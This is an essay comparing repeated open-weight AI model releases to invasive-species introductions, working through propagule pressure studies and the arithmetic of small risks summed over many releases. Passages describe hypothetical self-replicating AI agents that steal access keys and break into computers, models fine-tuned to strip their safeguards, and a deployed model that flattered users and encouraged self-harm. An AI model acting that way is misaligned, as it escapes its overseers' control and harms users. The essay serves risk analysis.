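# Open-weight AI releases as repeated introductions: what propagule pressure in invasion biology does and does not show

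## Invasive species, open weights and the comparison between them

Invasion biology is the study of species that people move to places where they are not native. In this field, propagule pressure means the total number of individuals of a species released in such a place, across all releases. Biologists have found that a species is more likely to establish itself when this number is larger, even though many single releases fail. An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers keep publishing such models, and nobody can take one back once it is published. The comparison raises the question of whether many releases are safe if each one is very unlikely to cause lasting harm.

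### How a species invades

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the world's biodiversity, lists four under *invasion stages*. In transport, people carry a species out of its native range, on purpose or by accident. In introduction, the species arrives outside that range. In establishment, it forms a self-sustaining population there, and in spread, that population expands into new territory. The barriers between stages are geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the local environment. *The spread of non‐native species* notes that later releases can also speed up the spread of a population that people founded years before.

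Establishment does not imply spread or harm. Some biologists treat harm as a further stage of invasion, "impact", according to *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)*, a study of a small invasive fish. Everyday talk of "invasive species" and some of the science blur the distinction between harm and the earlier stages. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* uses "invasive" only for species whose range grows dramatically after they establish, while IPBES uses it only for established species that do damage, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains.

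Each stage has its own probability of failure. According to the goby study, there is often a quiet period between establishment and spread, so a small population that has caused no alarm for years may have failed or may be about to grow.

Propagule pressure matters mostly at the step from introduction to establishment. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) separates two ways to raise this pressure. People can release more individuals at once (propagule size) or make more separate releases (propagule number).

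The European starling is a good example because people released it in America more than once, with different results. According to *Multi-isotopic (δ2H, δ13C, δ15N) tracing of molt origin for European starlings*, people released 100 of the birds in New York's Central Park in 1890–1891, so the propagule pressure there was 100. If there was one release each year, the propagule number was two and the average propagule size was 50. The population grew to about 200 million within a century, according to *Recent beak evolution in North American starlings after invasion*, though recent estimates are less than half that. The birds eat crops, spread disease to livestock and collide with aircraft.

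People released 35 pairs of starlings at Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892, and an observer still saw some there in 1901. But *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* concludes that the Portland release failed, because a later author gave 1943 as the first record of the species in Oregon. By then starlings from the east had crossed the country. Someone who had watched only the Portland release would have judged the starling a poor invader, but the hundred birds released in New York left millions of descendants. The number of birds released therefore did not by itself determine whether a release succeeded.

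### What it means to publish a model's weights

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program gives useful outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of that money goes into producing the weights, which fit in files that anyone who has them can copy.

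Many companies keep those files to themselves. A customer sends a request over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer. The company can therefore screen requests and answers, look for signs of abuse, close a customer's account, and change or withdraw the model. Users do find prompts that get around the safeguards of closed models, but the company can respond when they do.

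A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. People who download the model can copy it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. Any filter that comes with the model is separate software that users can leave out.

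They can also alter the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A model made this way, or by merging or compressing published weights, is a derivative model. Most derivatives are probably harmless or useful. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

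In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which deters casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

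There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine a model directly, and people with little money can adapt it, for example to a minority language that no large company serves. Users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure. Much of this value comes from the lack of central control, which also makes a bad release hard to correct.

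### Matching the parts

No published work appears to apply the term "propagule pressure" to open-weight models. The closest is *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which gives a mathematical model of when a population of AI agents that break into computers to start more agents will grow or die out. Two earlier papers make a looser comparison. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become "like an invasive species" and outcompete humans, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the same image. The comparison concerns what an invader does after it arrives and leaves open how many arrivals an invasion takes.

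So most of the pairings below are proposals. The exception is the counterpart of the individual, which follows Crawley and Tanaka's definition of a "unit" as an active AI system together with its tools, memory and budget of computing resources.

| In an invasion | Proposed counterpart for open weights | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: one organism | One running copy of a model, with the tools and computing power it needs to act | Weights on a disk do nothing, and one download can start many running copies or none |
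| Release: one occasion on which people put individuals into a new place | One introduction: an occasion on which somebody puts a copy to use outside the developer's control, with some chance of lasting harm | Publication is one event, but any number of introductions can follow from it |
| Habitat: the climate, food, competitors and predators at the site | The computers, money, users and security defences that a copy meets | People can change this habitat on purpose, partly in response to earlier releases |
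| Establishment: a self-sustaining population | Running copies that replace their own losses, or a harmful use that persists | Only the running copies form a population in the biological sense |
| Harm: damage to wildlife, farming or health | Lasting harm to people or society | Some of the worst harms need no establishment at all |

"Release" is the most confusing term in the comparison. Biologists use it for animals that have left the cage, but a developer releases a model by putting files on a website, and nobody may have run them yet. In terms of the IPBES barriers, publication removes captivity for every future copy at once, and the introductions come later, as people put copies to use. One publication might therefore amount to one introduction or to millions, so anyone counting introductions has to state the unit.

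Successive model releases also differ from repeated introductions of one species. The starlings released in 1890 and 1891 belonged to the same species, but a developer's next model is a different model and usually a more capable one. Biologists use the term colonization pressure for the number of species that people introduce to a place. A steady run of new models resembles this more than it resembles propagule pressure, which is closer to many people running copies of one model. There is no reason to expect the chance of harm to stay the same from one model to the next. It may well rise, because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

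### Three kinds of lasting harm

"Lasting harm" can mean at least three different things, and the comparison with invasive species fits each of them differently.

The comparison fits best for a self-sustaining AI population, meaning running copies of AI systems that keep themselves going and replace their losses without any human's consent. A chatbot that its owner chooses to run at home for ten years does not count. Crawley and Tanaka describe how such a population might add members. Agents could steal the keys that give access to a paid AI service, or break into other people's computers and run an open-weight model there. The population would lose members when computing budgets run out or when defenders find copies and shut them down. These gains and losses correspond to births and deaths, so biologists' reproduction number, R, can be used here too. It is the average number of new working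 copies that one copy produces before it is removed. The population tends to grow if R is above one and shrink if R is below one. Whether any released model could reach an R above one is a factual question that the comparison cannot answer. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a response to a critic of their work on AI that evolves, shows that even specialists who take the danger seriously disagree about how near it is.

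A lasting rise in misuse is different because people sustain it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models do not copy themselves, so their spread depends on offenders altering, sharing and running them. The nearest biological case is perhaps a plant that survives only where gardeners tend it, which biologists would not count as established, however common it became. The comparison still holds for persistence, since a harmful practice can take hold and outlast any one user or website. But the original question's premise that lasting harm is "very unlikely" is already doubtful for this kind of harm, because open-weight image models have already led to it.

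The third possibility is a single catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. NTIA's *public safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, considers whether widely available weights could help non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It notes that published weights reach more people and are easy to pass on. This kind of harm doesn't require a population to survive or a practice to spread. One success is enough, and the damage lasts even if every copy of the model disappears the next day. Most of what biologists know about why small founding groups die out is therefore irrelevant here, and only the idea of many attempts, each with a small chance of success, still applies.

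The three also differ in how much warning they would give. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can safely wait for the first small disaster from criminal misuse, because governments overreact to disasters and would soon ban open weights. It argues that waiting would be folly with a hostile superintelligent AI, which would stay hidden until it was ready. The post admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that no small attack may come between the model that makes attackers slightly more effective and the model that makes them vastly more so. Another problem with waiting seems at least as serious. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but it would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

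### Why a low chance per release leaves the question open

The per-introduction chance, p, is the probability that one introduction leads to the lasting harm under discussion, and N is the number of introductions over a stated period. Someone who calls a particular release safe is usually claiming that its p is low. The safety of many releases taken together also depends on N, because small chances add up.

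Policymakers already face a similar problem. One common way to judge an open-weight release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. The reasoning is that if a rival's model can already do something dangerous, one more model that can do it may change little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that these increases can compound into a substantial total even when each one looks acceptable. The problem is harder to manage because developers make separate decisions about their own releases and nobody is responsible for the total risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the EU, the United States, China and the UK, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

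None of this proves that many releases are dangerous. If p is small enough, the total risk stays low even when N is very large, and p may fall over time if defences improve faster than the models do. The total risk also depends on whether the introductions are independent. A thousand attempts that all rely on the same security flaw are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because fixing that flaw would stop them all.

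## What biologists have measured about repeated introductions

Biologists have records of which introductions succeeded and which failed, so they can test whether releasing more individuals, or releasing them more often, makes success more likely. Most of the evidence concerns how many individuals people released. Much less of it isolates the effect of the number of separate releases, which matters more for an AI model that many people use on many occasions.

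### How strongly numbers predict establishment

Cassey and colleagues searched about 3,000 papers for statistical tests of whether propagule pressure predicts establishment, and 56 studies met their criteria. These studies reported 96 results, 61 on vertebrates, 25 on invertebrates and 10 on plants. The team converted each result into a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities vary together, and then applied Fisher's z, a standard transformation that makes correlations easier to average. The mean on this scale, written Zr, was 0.47. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.34 and 0.59 (the 95% credible interval).

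A Zr of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, about 0.19, so propagule pressure accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in whether populations establish. Cassey and colleagues argue that few if any other factors have such consistent support. Still, most of the variation depends on other things, such as the species, the site and luck.

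In experiments, researchers start many small populations with different numbers of founders, keep them for more than one generation and count how many populations survive. Cassey and colleagues combined the eleven such studies that had enough raw data. Each tenfold rise in the number of founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (95% credible interval 7.0 to 18.5).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If ten founders have a 10% chance of establishing, their odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. With a hundred founders, the odds become 0.11 × 11.1, or about 1.23, which is a chance of about 55%. The two ends of the interval give chances of 44% and 67%.

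Success rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders and was close to its maximum by 100, so extra animals beyond that added little. Very small groups occasionally succeed too. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*.

The average may overstate the effect of propagule pressure itself. Studies that looked only at propagule pressure reported stronger effects than studies that also included other variables. Propagule pressure may partly be a proxy for another factor that helps a species establish, such as how many young it produces each year. Cassey and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation: adding any correlated variable to a model leaves less variation for the others to explain.

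Some biologists also suspected that the pattern came largely from New Zealand, where acclimatisation societies released foreign birds and left unusually good records. Eight of the 56 studies used those records. The effect in those studies was larger, with a Zr of 0.74, but its interval (0.48 to 0.99) overlaps the one for the whole dataset. Cassey and colleagues therefore found no good evidence for a "Kiwi" effect.

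### Many small releases or one large one

Of the 96 results, 26 relied on indirect measures, such as how many 19th-century plant catalogues offered a species. The other 70 used direct counts, 56 of individuals and only 14 of releases. Cassey and colleagues found no difference in strength between these two groups, but they could have missed a difference with only 14 results for releases. The 11 experiments all varied the number of founders. The 11.1-fold figure therefore does not measure the effect of making ten times as many releases.

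Historical records suggest that repetition matters. *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* cites an analysis of 496 deliberate introductions of 79 bird species to New Zealand, in which repeated introduction was the strongest predictor of establishment. But people who release a species more often usually release more individuals in total. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep the total fixed.

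Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested repeated introductions with red flour beetles. They set up 842 populations in small boxes of food made mostly from corn flour, which was harsher for the beetles than the wheat flour they came from. Each box was due to receive 20 beetles, either all at once or as ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five. By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations with five releases were alive, compared with about 80% of those with one or two.

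Part of that gap comes from timing, because the boxes with five releases had received new beetles most recently. When Koontz and colleagues checked each population three generations after its own last release, five releases still had the highest rate, at 99%, but the difference from a single release was no longer statistically significant.

Other experiments had different results. Sinclair and Arnott (2016), in *Strength in size not numbers*, also kept the total number of animals released fixed, using a small shrimp-like crustacean. According to Koontz and colleagues, one large release produced larger populations and better survival than several small ones. Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblanche (2021), in *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, found that splitting up a release of flies made almost no difference overall, although it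 helped the flies in extreme cold and hurt them in extreme heat.

One likely reason for the conflict is the Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when few others are around, for example because they cannot find mates. Several small groups may then all fail where one large group would succeed. Koontz and colleagues cite simulations in which small repeated releases did better than large ones without an Allee effect, but worse with one. Running copies of an AI model don't need mates, so this advantage of a large release probably does not carry over. Similarly, Cassey and colleagues found a weaker effect of numbers in plants than in animals, and suggest that this may be because many plants can reproduce alone.

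The experiments with a fixed total also address a narrower question than the one about open weights. They divide a set number of individuals among different numbers of introductions, whereas each additional person who starts using an open-weight model adds to the total. Most of the biological evidence indicates that a larger total helps a population establish.

### Why repetition can help

The simplest reason more releases help is that each one is another chance to meet good conditions. A hard winter can kill a thousand birds as easily as ten if they all arrive in the same autumn, but birds that arrive the next year may meet a mild winter. Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, attributes the benefit of more releases mainly to this protection against a changeable environment. Larger releases mainly protect against chance deaths within a small group. The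 argument that many small chances add up relies on the benefit of more releases, so it holds only to the extent that conditions differ from one release to the next.

Later arrivals can also rescue a failing population. Among the 602 beetle populations that were due more than one release, 104 died out at some point and started again when the next beetles arrived. Twelve of them did so at least twice. Populations that had died out once were less likely to be alive at the end (82% against 92%). Someone who recorded only the first release would have counted all 104 as failures.

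New arrivals can also bring genetic variety. A small founding group usually carries little of it, which limits how well its descendants can adapt. The brown anole, a small lizard, shows how repeated introductions can increase that variety. In *Genetic variation increases during biological invasion by a Cuban lizard*, Kolbe and colleagues (2004) inferred from DNA comparisons that the species had reached Florida at least eight times from different parts of its native range. In a summary of the work, Kolbe traces these arrivals to Cuba, Belize and the Bahamas.

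Lizard lineages that had lived apart interbred in Florida, and the populations there now have substantially more genetic variety than native ones. Florida has become the source of recent introductions elsewhere in the world. *Admixture determines genetic diversity and population differentiation in the biological invasion*, a later study of the same lizard, found that genetic variety within a population rose with the number of places its founders came from. Eight introductions from a single Cuban town would presumably have added much less variety.

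Kolbe and colleagues suggest that this variety may be one key to the anole's success. Their data show that the variety exists, but not that a less varied population would have failed. The beetle experiment adds some indirect evidence, because its populations did better than a simulation without genetics or evolution had predicted, even though all the beetles came from the same stock. Koontz and colleagues suspect that newcomers reduced inbreeding or kept populations alive long enough to adapt. They also warn that too many newcomers can dilute any local adaptation that has begun. For open weights, the nearest counterpart to genetic variety is the variety among derivative models.

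### The dispute over bird records

In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper (2019) challenged the evidence on birds, which make up much of the historical record. They analyzed 832 introductions from a published worldwide database. Releases of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28% of the time and releases of 11 to 100 succeeded 34% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then sorted all 832 introductions into 38 size classes and again found no significant trend.

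They also objected to the records. Many give only the total number of birds released over the years, so birds added to a thriving population count as founders. One entry lists more than four million common pheasants. If people keep releasing a species because it is already doing well, a large total may be a result of success rather than its cause.

Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, re-analysed the same 832 introductions. The 38 classes contained between 4 and 227 introductions each, and when they weighted the classes by size, they found a clear positive trend. To address the pooled totals, they cite their earlier work, in which the number released also predicted success among birds that people had released only once. That work also found that early success did not consistently lead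 to more releases. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides in advance how many animals to release.

Moulton and Cropper's own table supports the re-analysis. Its classes for releases of more than 100 birds add up to 142 successes out of 297, or 48%, compared with 28% for the smallest releases. They had also run an ordinary regression on the individual introductions and found a significant positive slope, but they set this result aside because the regression combined such different species, places and times. When Blackburn and colleagues allowed for the type of bird and the location, the slope became steeper.

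The re-analysis is more convincing on whether the effect exists, although three of its four authors had also worked on the 2018 meta-analysis. But the effect is much smaller in the bird records than in the experiments. In the simple regression, a tenfold rise in founders multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, or about 2.6 after allowing for bird type and location. A 10% chance would then become about 13% or 22%, whereas the experiments suggest 55%. Part of the gap is probably because the bird records include many very large releases, for which adding more birds makes little difference.

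### When numbers are not enough

Moulton and Cropper report that people released 85,000 chukar partridges in Minnesota, yet the species did not establish there. Common pheasants failed in nine southeastern US states however many birds people released. These failures had more to do with the place than with the birds. Of 13 game bird species that always failed in the continental United States, ten had succeeded elsewhere.

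Blackburn and colleagues agree that even a large founding population cannot overcome an unsuitable environment. They cite a global analysis of birds in which propagule pressure explained more than any other single variable, but less than the features of the location combined. Repeating an introduction helps when the chance of success is small but real, or when conditions later improve, but it hardly helps at an unsuitable site where the chance is close to zero.

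Introducing more individuals can sometimes overcome resistance from the species already living at a site. The ecologist Charles Elton proposed in 1958 that a diverse community keeps newcomers out. Von Holle and Simberloff (2005), in *Ecological resistance to biological invasion overwhelmed by propagule pressure*, tested this with forest plants beside a Virginia stream that floods naturally. They varied the number of resident species, the exposure to flooding and the number of introduced plants. The number of introduced plants mattered far more than the other two factors.

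The word "overwhelmed" in their title is a little too strong, because the density of resident plants, which varied naturally, remained one of the two main constraints on invasion, even though plant diversity did not keep newcomers out. In an interview with ScienceWatch, Von Holle described the best predictor as the number of introduced species together with the number of individuals of each, so the experiment partly measured colonization pressure as well as propagule pressure.

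To predict the effect of more releases at a given site, biologists need the shape of the curve that links releases to risk. The US National Academies note that this shape is unknown for species carried in ships' ballast water. If the curve were a straight line, halving the releases would halve the risk, but if it flattened at the top, the same cut might barely reduce the risk. Stringham and Lockwood (2021), in *Managing propagule pressure to prevent invasive species establishments*, calculated that estimates of the chance of establishment can vary by more than 50% without information on the size and number of releases and the shape of the curve. All three are uncertain for open-weight models.

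### How often establishment leads to harm

The studies so far count a population as a success if it survives, whether or not it does damage. According to a well-known rule of thumb, the "tens rule", about 10% of introduced species establish and about 10% of those become invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. The original 1996 analysis relied on small groups of species, mainly plants, in Britain and Australia.

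Later work has found higher rates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Of the species that people had introduced to the other continent, about 50% became established, and about 50% of those spread, or about one in four overall. But they measured spread, and a species can spread without doing much harm.

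*Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used records of more than 12,000 plant species to calculate what share of established species had negative effects. In well-studied regions the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, with higher rates on islands and in the tropics. Even at the top of that range, most established species had no recorded harmful effect. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the US research centre where Pfadenhauer and Bradley work, proposes a "twenties rule" as a better global guide. It says the tens rule still fits the northeastern states and nearby Canadian provinces, where the average is 11.1%.

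These percentages don't estimate p, the chance that a single introduction succeeds, because they are based on counts of species, not releases. A plant that took hold on the fiftieth attempt is counted as one success, and its 49 failures are left out. Where biologists have figures for separate introductions, success is fairly common. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a worldwide set of 1,466 bird introductions, 49% of which led to establishment. Someone who calls lasting harm from an open-weight model "very unlikely" presumably means a much smaller chance, and field data on species provide little evidence about chances as low as one in a million.

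A computer simulation in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* (Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral, 2021) comes closer. It modelled an island where either one or ten foreign plants arrived every year for a thousand years. About 2.6 million plants arrived across 480 runs, but only 28 species spread beyond the place where they landed. Runs with ten arrivals a year produced almost four times as many of these species as runs with one. The arrivals came from a pool of 100 species, so this simulation, too, mixes propagule pressure with colonization pressure.

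## How small chances add up over many releases

In the island simulation by Vedder and colleagues, only about one species spread for every 90,000 plants that arrived. A prediction that a particular plant would not spread would almost certainly have been right, even though some species did spread. If introductions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of another, the chance that at least one introduction leads to spread is easy to calculate from the chance for a single introduction.

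### The formula

Suppose each introduction succeeds with probability p. Success here has the biologist's meaning, so for open weights it is the lasting harm that everyone hopes to avoid. One introduction fails with probability 1 − p, two independent ones both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

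1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the formula becomes approximately 1 − e^(−Np). This depends only on Np, the expected number of successes. A thousand introductions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success carry almost the same risk as a million that each have a one-in-a-million chance.

| Chance per introduction (p) | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | N for a 50% chance |
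|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 6,930 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | about 693,000 |

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the expected number of successes is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. The other 37% of the time there are none, and the cases with two or more successes bring the average up to one. The last column comes from setting (1 − p)^N equal to one half, which gives N of about 0.69/p.

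While Np, the expected number of harmful introductions, is well below one, doubling the number of introductions roughly doubles the risk of harm. Once Np is well above one, harm is nearly certain and further introductions hardly change the risk. If each introduction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, even a million introductions give only a 0.1% chance of harm.

### How well the formula fits species

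Biologists apply the same formula to a single release, with p as the chance that one founder leaves a surviving lineage and N as the number of founders. The experiments that Cassey and colleagues combined allow a rough check. Suppose a group of ten founders establishes 10% of the time and so fails 90% of the time. A hundred founders amount to ten such groups. If the founders act independently, all ten groups fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the hundred founders establish about 65% of the time. The combined experiments give about 55%, with a range that reaches 67%, so the formula's result is on the high side but compatible with them.

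The formula fits less well as the starting chance rises. At a starting chance of 1%, the two nearly agree: the formula gives just under 10% and the measured effect gives just over 10%. At 20%, the formula gives 89%, while the measured effect gives about 74% (64% to 82%). This is mildly encouraging for applying the formula to open-weight releases, where the chances in question are small, but checking a one-in-a-million chance this way would require starting millions of populations.

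Real introductions depart further from the formula. In the bird records, for example, success rises much more slowly with the number of founders. In *Quantifying invasion risk*, Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014) suggest one reason measured curves are often flatter than the formula's. Some places suit a species better than others, and these differences lower the success rate most in large releases. A small release often fails even at a good site, but a large one would nearly always succeed there, so the success rate of large releases depends mostly on how many sites are bad. If a third of the sites are hopeless, the average success rate can't rise above two thirds, however many animals people release at each.

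Dung beetles show both patterns. Australia's national science agency released them across the country between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. In *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, Duncan (2016) fitted the formula to results for two species. In *Onitis alexis*, 46 of 98 releases established, and the formula with a single p fitted as well as a version in which p varied between sites. An average beetle's chance of founding a surviving lineage was about 0.0019. If every beetle had that chance, a release of 60 would establish about 11% of the time and a release of 500 about 61% of the time. Even for this species, the number of beetles released did not predict well which releases would succeed.

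For *Onthophagus gazella*, the formula fitted the 293 releases worse than a model that left out the number of beetles, because temperature determined almost every outcome. All 37 releases failed where the average temperature in the wettest three months was below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it was above 25°C. Adding beetles at a cold site made almost no difference. But the species needed only one warm site to establish somewhere in Australia, and there were many.

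Founders may also help one another, which makes the formula wrong in the other direction. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability* uses a version where a release of n individuals fails with probability q^(n^c), where q is the chance that one individual fails. If the exponent c is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If c is above 1, individuals do worse in small groups, as under an Allee effect. If c is 2 and ten founders again establish 10% of the time, one release of a hundred almost always succeeds, while ten separate releases of ten have a 65% chance of at least one success. People who misuse a model without knowing of each other are like the separate releases, while copies that cooperate might be more like the large group.

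### When the chances are unequal

The people who run an open-weight model probably differ at least as much as the beetles' sites did. A student who uses it to summarise lecture notes poses almost no danger, while a criminal group that uses it to break into hospitals poses a lot. We can allow for this by giving each user a separate chance of success, p₁, p₂ and so on, and multiplying the chances of failure together. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

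If a thousand independent users each have a probability of success of p = 0.0005, the chance of at least one success is 39%. If one user has p = 0.5 and the other 999 have no chance of success, the average p is still 0.0005, but the chance of at least one success rises to 50%. Any other way of dividing the same total probability among a thousand independent users gives a result between 39% and 50%.

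So the average gives a tolerable estimate of the total risk, but it is very hard to find in the second group. Someone who examined a hundred of that group's members at random would have a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one and concluding that the whole group was safe. The two groups also need different precautions. Stopping any one person in the first group leaves the risk at 39%, but stopping the dangerous person in the second removes it. The few most dangerous introductions therefore matter more than the average one.

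In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query to an AI model was to produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. Risk was similarly concentrated, with much of it often coming from the queries with the highest probabilities. The team took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

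Forecasts of the total risk were rougher. Starting from 1,000 queries, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A simpler method, fitting a standard curve to all the queries, was off by a factor of about 300. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very likely to cause harm. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts.

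*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested several models by sending each prompt three times. All three answers were safe in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures. But three tries are too few to rule out occasional failures, since a pair that fails 10% of the time would still give three safe answers 73% of the time.

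### What a clean record proves

Suppose people have made n independent introductions and none has led to lasting harm. This is evidence that p, the chance of lasting harm from each introduction, is low. The upper 95% confidence bound on p is the largest value that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no lasting harm in n introductions. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the approximation works for n above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

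A thousand introductions without harm therefore put an upper bound of only about 0.003 on p. If p were 0.003, any thousand introductions, past or future, would have about a 5% chance of passing without harm, so the chance of harm in the next thousand would be about 95%. After a million introductions without harm, the bound falls to about three in a million, and the next thousand would carry a risk of at most about 0.3%. But if use is growing quickly, the coming year may contain more introductions than the whole record so far.

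The 95% figure is an upper limit allowed by the record, not a forecast. A forecast also needs a prior, a judgement about how likely each value of p was before the record began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that priors meant to be neutral give very different answers when nothing has gone wrong yet. After a thousand clean introductions, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives a 50% chance of harm in the next thousand, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 29%. Neither prior is realistic, since both assume that p is as likely to be above one half as below it before any introductions are observed.

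Real background knowledge can change the answer far more. Winkler and colleagues describe a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk. An older dye had caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. When they started from that figure and assumed a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75%, their estimate of the new dye's risk was 0.022%. Applying this reasoning to a new open-weight model requires a comparable case with a known risk, and an earlier, less capable model may be a poor comparison.

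The same limits apply to the tests that developers run before publishing a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a standard set of 520 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in a hundred prompts would pass this test only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. But a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 independent prompts to keep the chance of a misleading pass below 5% for a model that fails once in 100,000.

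Testers can learn more from fewer trials if their methods separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur describes a hypothetical expert campaign that draws harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When a model withstands one such campaign, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But to learn those percentages, testers have to try the method on models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

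A record can also show no harm because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients took part and for how long. An AI-related harm could go unnoticed at first, as an introduced species can before it spreads.

### What the calculations assume

The basic formula assumes that the introductions are independent, p is constant, N is a well-defined count, and one success is enough to matter. Each assumption needs evidence before anyone applies the formula to open weights.

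Introductions are not independent when they share a cause of success or failure. Suppose p is 0.001 for all of a thousand users if a certain security flaw exists and zero for all of them if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is again 0.0005, but the chance of any harm is half of 63%, or about 32%, instead of the 39% under independence. The expected number of harms is the same, so when any harm occurs, more harms occur on average. Dependence also makes a test with no failures weaker evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that if a test consists of groups of 25 similar prompts, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts would then provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

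If p varies, a record from one setting may be weak evidence about another. Kaur found that prompts in two standard safety tests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 queries from real users. Most of those queries were ordinary, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send. But without evidence linking test prompts to real use, a clean test gives no upper bound on harm in real use. The chance may also change over time as attackers learn and defences improve.

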